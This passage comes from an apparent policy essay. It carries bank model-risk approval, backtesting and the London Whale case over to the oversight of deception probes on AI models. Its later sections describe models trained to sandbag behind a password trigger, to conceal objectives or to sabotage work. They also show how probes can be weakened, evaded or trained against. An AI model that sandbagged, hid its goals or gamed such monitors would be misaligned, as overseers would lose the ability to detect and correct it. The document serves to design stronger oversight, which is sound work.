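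In April 2026 the agencies replaced this text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the three parts of validation but relaxes the expectations around them. The agencies expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. Validation should generally come before first use, though an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier, with limits or closer monitoring. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

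Kelly (2026), a former senior regulator, takes a favourable view in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, arguing that the old guidance encouraged box-ticking validations that protected banks from their supervisors more than from losses, and that validators now have to work out when a model can be expected to perform well. Kelly may be right about the paperwork, but JPMorgan's experience in 2012 suggests that whether anyone listens to a validation unit can depend on its place in the organisation.

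A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but criticizes the agencies for not saying what should replace it.

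Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, had already argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that treating generative AI as just another bank model would be a category error. A valuation model can only calculate values, while a language model can do many things that nobody specified, so Hsu thinks standard validation does not work for it. This objection applies less to a probe, which has a single output that validators know how to test. However, the probe takes its inputs from a language model and can stop working when that model changes. It is unclear whether a bank's examiners would treat the probe as a conventional model or as part of the excluded system.

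### What inspectors found in approved models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a Targeted Review of Internal Models in 2016. Between 2017 and 2019, its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering models for market risk, credit risk (borrowers who don't repay) and counterparty risk (trading partners who don't pay). The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings and estimated that about a third had a material effect, for example on a bank's capital requirement.

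Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier holdings count for more. According to an ECB press release (2021), the review raised this total by about €275 billion, or 12%, for the models it investigated. At the basic Basel minimum of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital to cover the increase.

The banks were already using these models to set their capital requirements, so approval had not ensured that the models followed the rules. Some findings may be weak evidence against the original approvals, because the ECB also wanted banks to apply the rules consistently, and a bank could have followed an older national interpretation in good faith. But honest mistakes should lower some estimates and raise others, and much of the effect should cancel out. The total instead rose by 12%, which suggests that the errors, or the choices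 that the rules left open, mostly favoured lower capital. Supervisors look harder for understated risk than for overstated risk, so some of the 12% may reflect their focus rather than the banks' bias.

The ECB still concluded that banks could continue to use internal models, in some cases under additional conditions. Its review supports combining approval with later inspections, though these take considerable work. The ECB's inspectors needed about three years on site. An oversight body that approved a probe based on a developer's documents and never inspected it afterwards would probably miss similar problems.

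### The London Whale

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 shows what can go wrong when a bank changes a model. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits. Traders in the office's London branch traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of companies, and their positions became so large that people called them the whale trades. A US Senate subcommittee investigated and published a report, and its chairman, Carl Levin, summarised the findings in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

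In the summer of 2011 the office's head of credit trading asked its senior quantitative analyst, Patrick Hagan, for a new VaR model that would produce lower figures. There was an argument for this. Hagan told the subcommittee that losses should have exceeded the bank's VaR on at least 5 days in 100 but had not done so once in the previous year. If the VaR was right and the days were independent, the probability of 250 days without an exception was

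0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000003

so the old model probably did overstate the risk during that year.

In January 2012 the office breached its own VaR limit and the limit for the entire bank on four consecutive days. Its staff rushed the new model through approval instead of reducing the office's positions. They expected the model to lower the portfolio's VaR by 44%. The bank's Model Review Group approved it even though questions remained about how it worked and how the office would run it. On its first day in use, the model lowered the figure by 50%, which put the office and the bank well below their limits.

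The traders kept buying, and between January and March the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in notional size (the face value of the contracts, much more than the bank could expect to lose). The new model showed none of the further limit breaches that the old one would have shown. The bank went back to the old model in May, after discovering that the new one depended on spreadsheets with manual data entry and faulty formulas. By December the losses had passed $6.2 billion. The subcommittee compared the two models over the period and found that the old one had been much more accurate.

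The new model was only one cause of the losses. The traders chose the positions, and managers could have let them buy anyway by openly raising the limit. But someone would then have had to argue that the bank should take more risk. Changing the model had the same effect as doubling the limit, but officially it was a technical improvement.

When the OCC later examined how JPMorgan approved its VaR models, it found 40 in use that the bank's own validation group had rejected. The bank had also used another model for several years without the required internal approval because the model's developers never supplied the documentation. The validation group had not told senior management. So the bank had the kind of independent unit the rules require, but staff could ignore it.

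In January 2012, a reviewer could have asked for both models to be run side by side on the same positions, as SR 11-7 recommended, and for the breach to be dealt with under the old model before the new one took effect. Hagan's argument about the missing exceptions would still have deserved consideration, but it concerned the previous year's positions, and the portfolio was changing quickly.

The Basel rules now require a bank to get its supervisor's approval before making any significant change to a model that sets its capital. JPMorgan calculated VaR at the 5% level for its internal limits and at the 1% level for its capital, so a rule that covered only the capital model could have missed a change to the model used for internal limits. An AI oversight body would face the same gap if it reviewed the probe results a developer submits but not the ones the developer uses to decide on a release.

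### What an approval would cover

For an activation-based claim, the approval would have to identify everything that affects the result. It might contain these parts:

| Part | What the approval would record | What would end the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact weights, and the numerical precision at which the model runs | Any further training, or compression to a lower precision |
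| Probe | Its weights, layer and training examples, and how it combines scores across a text | Retraining, or a change of layer or method |
| Threshold | The cut-off score, with the false-positive rate and recall measured there | Any change to the cut-off |
| Domain of use | The languages, tools, types of user and standing instructions in the tests | Use outside these conditions |
| Claim | The exact conclusion, such as "catches 90% of planted lies about tool results" | Use of the result to support a broader conclusion |

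The domain of use is the hardest part to define. A trading desk has a known set of products, while people use a general-purpose language model for almost anything. Few reviewers of the Bird Labs model would have thought to list account types. The safer rule is to count every untested condition as outside the domain. For a public chatbot, this might leave most conversations without approved evidence. Developers would reasonably complain, but the alternative is to approve a claim about conversations that nobody has tested.

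Changes to the threshold or the probe give a developer the same opportunity that JPMorgan's traders had. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model for which the probe flags more than 1.5% of test conversations. The probe flags too many, and an engineer proposes a new probe that flags half as many. The engineer may well be right that most of the alarms were false. To find out, a reviewer can run both probes on the same labelled conversations, here 100 deceptive and 10,000 honest ones:

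| Probe | Deceptive flagged | Honest flagged | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| New, if it is better | 94 | 4 | 98 |
| New, if it is only less sensitive | 60 | 38 | 98 |

Both versions of the new probe halve the alarms and bring the developer below its limit, but one misses 40 deceptive conversations, while the old probe missed 5. The reviewer cannot tell the two versions apart by the number of alarms, so they need to be tested on conversations already known to be deceptive or not.

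Requiring a year of test results for a single AI model is unrealistic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and AISI's report on tests of Mythos 5.2 came out only about six months apart. A developer could instead build a record for its method. For instance, it could show that probes built by the same written procedure had found planted deception in each of its last five models, and then run a shorter test on the new one. The record would be evidence that the procedure usually works, but the shorter test would still be necessary to check that it had worked on the new model.

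### Whether developers should have to rely on the measurement

A counterpart to the Basel rule on daily use would require developers to use the approved probe in their own decisions, such as which conversations their staff read or whether a release goes ahead. Outsiders have little reason to trust a probe that its developer doesn't trust enough to act on. Daily use would also expose errors, because the people reading flagged conversations would notice how many alarms were false, and it would discourage developers from building a probe only to satisfy the oversight body.

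JPMorgan's experience provides evidence on both sides. The bank relied on VaR to set limits on its traders, which is why they wanted a lower figure. It used another model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, to calculate capital but not to manage risk from day to day. At the end of February 2012, this model estimated the office's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, more than four times its estimate less than seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage", and the traders made some of their most damaging trades in the second half of March.

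The model estimated a loss that the portfolio should exceed in only 1% of years under severe stress, so the figure's close match with the eventual loss of $6.2 billion was partly luck. Levin's letter overstates the model's accuracy by treating the match as a successful prediction. The sudden jump was still a correct warning, but nobody was required to act on it. In early March the head of credit trading proposed lowering this model's results too, as the office had done with VaR.

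A requirement to rely on the probe therefore makes sense only with strict control over changes. Otherwise, the requirement gives the developer's staff a reason to weaken the probe as soon as it gets in their way.

Unlike banks, AI developers can also train the model until the probe stops raising alarms. This could make the model more honest or teach it to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect, and the probe's score would look the same in both cases. The requirement should cover monitoring and release decisions but rule out training on the approved probe's scores. A developer that wants to use a probe in training could build a second one from different examples and keep the approved one out of training. Levin objected to JPMorgan's two versions of VaR because they gave regulators and investors different figures for no apparent benefit. Using two probes would have a benefit, and the developer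 could report both results.

### A model fine-tuned a week after approval

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Suppose an oversight body approves a deception probe, and a week later the developer fine-tunes the model to give customers shorter answers. This changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval ends. Ending the approval may seem excessive for such a small change.

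An invented example shows why it may not be. Say the probe's scores for honest responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for deceptive responses have a mean of 4 and the same spread. With the threshold at 2.33, the probe flags 1% of honest responses and 95% of deceptive ones. Fine-tuning changes the activations and can therefore move the scores, even though the probe and the threshold stay the same:

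| | Honest flagged | Deceptive flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |
| Only deceptive scores fall, by 1.5 | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |

If all scores fall by 1, the probe misses a quarter of deceptive responses instead of a twentieth. The developer might think it had improved, because false alarms almost disappear and the AUROC stays the same, but could notice the shift on ordinary conversations and adjust the threshold. If only the scores for deceptive responses fall, the developer would need a test with known deceptive responses to detect the change, because nearly all ordinary conversations are honest and would look the same as before.

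The effect of a week of fine-tuning on a probe's scores depends on the model and the training, and many small changes may do no harm. The oversight body could do a basic check with little effort by running the probe on 200 responses known to be deceptive. A probe that still catches 95% should flag about 190, give or take 6, and one that has dropped to 75% should flag about 150.

The developer also has to repeat the original measurement after fine-tuning. Even if the probe still works, the clean result came from the old weights, and the fine-tuning may have made the model more deceptive.

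Under a workable rule, any change to the weights would automatically end the approval, and the developer could get a provisional one once the changed model passed this quick check on honest and deceptive examples. Kelly reads SR 26-2 as letting banks do something similar when a model is deteriorating quickly, by approving its replacement conditionally after a minimal validation and finishing the full validation later. The provisional approval should expire after a few weeks, or a developer that fine-tunes often could rely on quick checks indefinitely. The developer should not have access to all of the examples, because it could train on them.

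A more basic objection is that approval does not suit systems that change constantly. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that controls built for models that stay the same between reviews fail when trading systems retrain continuously. They propose monitoring such systems in operation, but demonstrate their monitor only on synthetic data. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, want bank supervisors to examine how a bank uses an AI system rather than the model inside it. The bank would record which version made each decision, try updates on a small share of cases first, and keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. Supervisors would collect test cases from past incidents and run them on every important system.

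An oversight body could adopt all of these measures. Switching back to the approved version would be especially useful after a failed check, because the developer could do it the same day. But Juneja and Sane's approach relies on harm that people can observe, trace to a cause and reverse. They accept that rules about process are better where outcomes are invisible or the damage is catastrophic, and a hidden objective could meet both conditions. So for claims about hidden objectives, monitoring a model in operation can supplement approval but not replace it.

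Models that customers fine-tune need a separate rule. Many companies fine-tune developers' models, and one approved model could have thousands of fine-tuned versions within months, more than any oversight body could review. Approval would have to cover only the developer's version, and a company that fine-tuned the model could not cite the original probe result for its own version until it had repeated the test. It would need the probe and the model's activations to do so, and customers who fine-tune through the developer's online service usually cannot see these.

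## Checking measurements against outcomes

Backtesting compares a bank's value at risk (VaR) with its actual daily results. The 1996 rules made it a formal test, and supervisors still use it in much the same form. For claims based on a model's activations, the closest substitute is usually a set of test cases with known answers.

### The 1996 backtest

At the end of each day, the bank calculates a one-day VaR at the 1% level for the positions it holds. If it loses more than this amount the next day, that day is an exception. Once a quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days), and the supervisor responds to the count. The capital requirement uses a ten-day VaR, but the Basle Committee thought a ten-day comparison would probably mean little, because large trading banks change their positions too much in that time.

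Positions change within a day too. Traders may lose money on something they bought that morning, which the VaR wasn't meant to cover, and customer fees can hide a loss that it should have covered. The Basel Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if nobody had traded. Its current rules require both versions and use whichever gives more exceptions. They also count any day for which the bank can't produce the figures as an exception.

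If the VaR is right and each day is independent of the others, the number of exceptions follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, and the probability of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. Adding up the terms gives the probability that an accurate model has a given number of exceptions or fewer. This is 89.2% for four exceptions, 95.9% for five, 99.97% for nine and 99.99% for ten. The Committee used these cumulative probabilities to define three zones:

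| Zone | Exceptions | Where the zone begins | What the supervisor presumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | At zero | Nothing is wrong |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5 to 9 | First count at which the cumulative probability reaches 95% | The model is inaccurate, unless the bank shows otherwise |
| Red | 10 or more | First count at which it reaches 99.99% | The model has a fault |

Results in the yellow and red zones normally raise the bank's capital requirement as well.

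The Committee chose three zones because it could not find a single cut-off that worked. It calculated how often different cut-offs would reject an accurate model, and how often they would accept models whose VaR covers too few days:

| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | Model covering 98% of days accepted | Model covering 97% accepted | Model covering 95% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
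| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If the test rejects models at seven exceptions, a model that covers only 97% of days instead of 99% still passes 37.5% of the time. That difference in coverage matters for capital. If daily results follow a bell curve, 97% coverage requires 1.88 standard deviations and 99% requires 2.33, so a bank whose true VaR is $10 million could report about $8.1 million and still have a better than one in three chance of passing.

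Over 1,000 trading days, a cut-off of 17 exceptions would keep both error rates below 3% for the same pair of models. But collecting that much data would take four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed both its model and its business.

Supervisors now also backtest each trading desk, with looser limits. A desk can no longer use the internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 1% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level. By the Committee's own probabilities, a desk whose VaR covers only 95% of days instead of 99% would stay within the 12-exception limit about half the time.

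### Exceptions in a crisis

These probabilities all assume that an exception on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. *Capital Requirements for Market Risks Based on Inhouse Models* (Hellwig and Staub, 1996) summarises a panel discussion at which the economist Hellwig criticised this assumption. The backtest treats a year as 250 repetitions of one experiment, but markets change, so it is unclear what a good record implies for the next year. He even doubted that it makes sense to call a model "accurate" under these conditions. He also objected that the count of exceptions ignores the size of the losses, so a bank with three losses of ten times its VaR is still in the green zone.

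The financial crisis showed how much the independence of exceptions matters. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examines daily figures from five large American banks, starting in most cases in the early 2000s. Over the whole period, four banks' exception rates did not differ significantly from 1%. But almost all the exceptions came after the crisis began in June 2007. Before then, the banks' VaRs were roughly twice as large as they needed to be, although fees included in the reported results made them look more cautious than they were. During the crisis, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%.

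A model can have the right exception rate on average and still fail when it is most needed. Twelve exceptions in five years is about 1% of 1,250 trading days, even if all twelve come in the last year. UBS's record was more extreme. According to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, the bank had 16 exceptions at the 1% level in a single quarter, its first since 1998. An accurate model would average fewer than one per quarter.

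The banks in O'Brien and Szerszeń's study estimated VaR from one to five years of past market movements, so data from calm years kept the figure low for months after markets had become volatile. For comparison, the researchers calculated a VaR from each bank's past trading results using GARCH, a method that gives recent volatility more weight. This VaR still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. The banks could therefore have reduced some of the clustering by improving their models. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) extended the study past the crisis and found that the banks' VaRs had become too cautious again.

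A simple calculation shows what clustering does to the three zones. Suppose that exceptions always come in groups of five. An accurate model still has 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but they now arrive as half a group a year. If the groups are independent of each other (a Poisson distribution), the error rates become:

| | Independent days | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model leaves the green zone | 10.8% | 39% |
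| Accurate model reaches the red zone | 0.03% | 9% |
| Model covering 97% of days stays in the green zone | 12.8% | 22% |

The test wrongly rejects more good models and accepts more bad ones. The Basle Committee knew of the problem and left it partly to supervisors' judgement. If a sudden change in markets caused ten exceptions, a supervisor could simply require the bank to update its model, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

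A probe's misses would probably cluster too. The probe could go a year without a known failure only because nobody has used a style of prompt that makes the model lie in a way the probe can't detect. If users then discover that style, the probe could miss hundreds of lies in a week.

### Comparing a simplified valuation with a full one

Backtesting takes a year, and a bad result doesn't show what is wrong with the model. The profit and loss attribution test, the other test each desk must pass, checks only whether the risk model's simplifications matter. The model has to revalue the whole portfolio under many possible market movements, so it usually leaves out some market factors and approximates others.

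After 250 days, the bank has two lists of daily results for the same unchanged positions, one from the risk model and one from the traders' more detailed pricing system. It compares them in two ways.

The Spearman correlation measures whether the two lists put the days in the same order. The bank ranks the days from worst to best in each list and takes the difference d between each day's two ranks. If there are no ties,

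ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), with n = 250

This is 1 if the order is identical and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance ignores the order and compares the overall spread of the results. For any amount, such as a loss of $1 million, the bank works out the share of days in each list with a result at or below it. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any amount. The current thresholds are:

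| Zone | Spearman correlation | | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and | below 0.09 |
| Amber | any other result | | |
| Red | below 0.70 | or | above 0.12 |

A desk in the red zone has to use the standardised approach until it returns to green and has met the backtesting limits over the past year.

The test needs both measures. If a risk model always shows exactly half of the true gain or loss, the ranks match perfectly and the correlation is 1, but if the results follow a bell curve, the distance is about 0.16, which is red. A risk model that produced the correct set of results but assigned them to the wrong days would have a distance of 0 and a correlation near 0.

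Even together, these tests miss some serious errors. If the risk model understates every gain and loss by a fifth, the correlation is still 1 and the distance is only about 0.05, so the desk will usually be in the green zone even though its VaR is a fifth too low. Rare losses are a bigger problem. Suppose the risk model omits a factor that matters only on the three worst days of the year, and shows those days as ordinary ones. The distance is then about 3/250, or 0.012, and the correlation is about 0.98. The backtest might record the three days as exceptions, but three exceptions are still within its green zone.

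### An attribution test for a model's internals

Some interpretability tools simplify a neural network much as a risk model simplifies a portfolio. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can try to label, but it loses some information. An oversight body could test the result by replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and comparing the output with the original. Banks must do something similar under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. They periodically feed the factors from their risk model into the traders' pricing models and show that this reproduces the actual prices. If a factor leads to substantially different prices, the supervisor may bar the bank from using it in its risk model.

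The Bird Labs model pursued its hidden goal only with enterprise customers, so a simplified account of the model could omit the goal and still reproduce every answer to a free user. If enterprise customers made up 1% of the test conversations, the account could match 99% of the answers. An average over ordinary conversations is therefore the wrong measure of whether an account captures a hidden goal. The test should include many unusual situations and report the worst result as well as the average.

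Probes are harder to test in this way because a probe produces a single score rather than reproducing what the model does, and there is no full valuation of deception to compare that score with. The nearest equivalent is a slower investigation of the same conversations, such as rerunning each one without the pressure to lie and checking whether the answer changes. This would show whether the probe agrees with the slower method, although both could be wrong. The banking test has the same limitation, since a mistake in the traders' pricing system can affect both lists.

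### What would count as an exception

At a bank, anyone with the two numbers can identify an exception. For an activation-based claim, there are two main candidates.

One is a confirmed incident that the monitor missed. For example, a customer proves that a model lied about deleting a file, and the developer's records show that the probe didn't flag it. A single such case disproves an absence claim. But the number of incidents found depends on how hard people look for them. If the developer's staff read only the conversations that the probe flags, they will never find a miss. Reading a random sample of the others would be fairer but very slow. In the earlier example of a probe with 95% recall, reviewers would read about 200,000 unflagged responses for each miss they found. Most known misses would come from complaints and accidents, so a low count would be weak evidence that the probe works.

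The other candidate is a planted faulty behaviour that the measurement missed. The tester knows how many faults were planted and can calculate the share missed. The weakness is that planted faults may not resemble those that arise unintentionally.

Either way, the oversight body needs to know why the miss happened. The Basle Committee asked banks to document every exception and sorted the explanations into four categories, which would also suit a probe:

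| Category | Example from a bank | Possible counterpart for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity of the model | An overseas office's positions are reported incorrectly | The probe did not run on some of the traffic |
| Accuracy that the bank could improve | The model has too few maturity bands | The probe often misses lies of omission |
| Bad luck, or markets that moved unexpectedly | A very unlikely loss occurs | The miss is one of the 5% that a 95% detection rate allows |
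| Trading during the day | A position changed after the VaR calculation | The developer fine-tuned the model after measuring it |

The Committee treated problems with basic integrity as the most serious. Once a bank had five exceptions, the Committee also required it to show that its model was sound. An AI developer should have the same burden of proof, because it has the records and an oversight body may not.

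An oversight body can also adapt the three zones to planted cases. Suppose a developer says its probe catches 95% of deceptive responses, and the oversight body tests it on 100 planted ones. Under the Basle Committee's rule, 0 to 8 misses fall in the green zone, 9 to 14 in the yellow zone and 15 or more in the red zone. A probe that catches only 90%, and so misses twice as many as the developer claims, would still be in the green zone 32% of the time.

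### How well auditors find planted behaviours

Most published tests of this kind evaluate whole investigations, in which the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Such an investigation is harder than running a probe for a named property, but closer to what is needed to support a claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective that involved exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be as low as 25% (the lower limit at 95% confidence).

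People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching the training data were important to the agents' success. Anthropic used this puzzle while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability. Another of its agents, which holds many test conversations, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models.

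AuditBench tests many more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue.

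The results for tools that used activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on the versions with the stronger training against confession. Results for individual behaviours varied even more. For example, the investigator noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without special tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

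Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the investigator didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A planted-behaviour test therefore measures a tool together with its user, and a developer's own experts might do better or worse with the same tool than an oversight body would.

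All of AuditBench's 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. In this game, run mainly by researchers at AISI, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, meaning doing badly on purpose to hide an ability.

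The red team had trained two of the models to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless the input contained a kind of password. Cedar did this on most tasks. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools. It performed badly with the usual four spaces and at its full ability with two. The other three models were harmless but odd. One overused double negatives, another switched languages while it reasoned, and the last was a small model with useless layers that made it look large.

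After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact a sandbagger. Following a deception probe would have led to somewhat better answers, since it correctly flagged a sandbagger on many tasks. But the probe also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had added partly to trigger it, and the blue team did not trust it enough to rely on it. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. A single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team now recognised Cedar as a sandbagger but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, and ended with two of the five models classified correctly.

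Five models are too few to conclude that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say that the ten models in their trial and final games allow no statistical guarantees. The game does show that a probe can fail because its users cannot tell its good readings from its bad ones.

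In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and added two harmless ones. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent, correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost in the averages. The audit tested behaviour rather than activations, but a developer that reported only a probe's average score over 20,000 conversations could likewise overlook a few very suspicious ones.

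### How many test cases are enough

Suppose that a measurement passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, a perfect record in n trials shows that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bank with no exceptions in 250 days has shown that its losses exceed the VaR on fewer than 1.2% of days.

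Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, and someone has to know the right answer in each one. If a reviewer needs five minutes to decide whether a response is deceptive, 300,000 responses take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. An oversight body could spread the work over many people or let another AI model do most of the labelling, but then the labels would contain errors, probably at a rate far above 1 in 100,000.

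The developer from the first example, which found no sign of deception in 20,000 conversations, could at best claim a rate below 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, and only if its probe never misses. If the probe catches only 60% of deceptive responses at the threshold used, the limit is 3/(20,000 × 0.6), or 1 in 4,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 2,500 deceptive ones daily and still be within that limit.

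The same calculation applies to detection. If a probe finds all 20 of 20 planted cases, the lowest detection rate still compatible with the result satisfies

r²⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.86

If a probe detects all 20 planted cases, we can be 95% confident only that it detects more than about 86% of cases like these. Showing a rate above 95% with the same confidence takes 59 detections without a miss, and showing a rate above 99% takes 299. A perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a detection rate of either 86% or 99%, but a clean result should lower suspicion less at the lower rate. With an initial 10% suspicion that a model is hiding something and a false-positive rate of 2%, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1.6% if the probe catches 86% of such cases, and to about 0.1% if it catches 99%.

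These figures also assume that the trials are independent, and test conversations often aren't. A developer might write 20 scenarios and let a language model produce 500 variations of each. If the probe misses one variation, it will probably miss many of the others. A standard correction for this is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where m is the number of variations per scenario and c is the correlation between their results. With 10,000 conversations, 500 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 196. The limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. For the same reason, AuditBench's 16 attempts on each of 56 models mostly provide information about 14 behaviours. A tool that found all 14 every time would have shown a detection rate above only about 81% for behaviours in general, and then only if a new behaviour resembled those 14.

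An oversight body should ask how many different situations a test covers before asking how many conversations it includes. It should also be suspicious of any claimed failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 unless the developer can show where several hundred thousand independent labels came from.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Having many planted cases doesn't help if natural faults look different inside the model. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which can leave an easily found trace in the activations, but a fault that arose gradually during ordinary training might not leave one.

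In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a fault affects how easily tools find it. They gave two small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and used seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that the different versions showed a quirk about equally often. Even so, the success of four tools for reading activations varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Quirks mixed into the model's regular training data were often among the hardest to find, and quirks were generally much harder still to find in new models trained on the quirky models' outputs. If natural faults are more like these hard-to-find quirks, tests with conventionally planted faults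 overstate how well the tools work.

Planting can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models with planted faults from two earlier studies and found that the training had damaged many of them, leaving some unable to hold a normal conversation. The logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they point towards, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models). Since planting can make faults either easier or harder to find, an oversight body cannot correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount from the detection rate.

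Wang and colleagues suggest checking a planted model before using it. The behaviour should appear when it is supposed to and not otherwise. The model should keep its knowledge and its ability to converse, its written reasoning should be hard to distinguish from the original model's, and its activations on unrelated text should not give the behaviour away. They also offer a partial remedy, which is to average the weights of the original and the planted model:

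new weights = (1 − q) × original + q × planted

A smaller q repairs more of the damage but weakens the behaviour. These checks can remove the most obvious differences between planted and natural faults, but they cannot show that the remaining differences don't matter, because nobody has a collection of confirmed natural faults for comparison.

Planted-behaviour tests are still worth requiring because they can expose measurements that don't work. If a deception probe misses lies that researchers planted, the developer has to explain why it would do better on lies that nobody planted. There may be a good explanation. Cedar, for example, was trained to imitate a weaker model and may never have represented this as deception, so a deception probe might have had nothing to detect. But in that case, the developer should stop citing the probe as evidence against that kind of sandbagging.

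One tool in AuditBench failed such a test. It pushed the target model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, which could plausibly make a model reveal hidden faults. With the tool, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the models' answers often described faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. On a new model with unknown faults, an investigator could have mistaken the same answers for evidence of real faults.

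## Access to the model and independent recomputation

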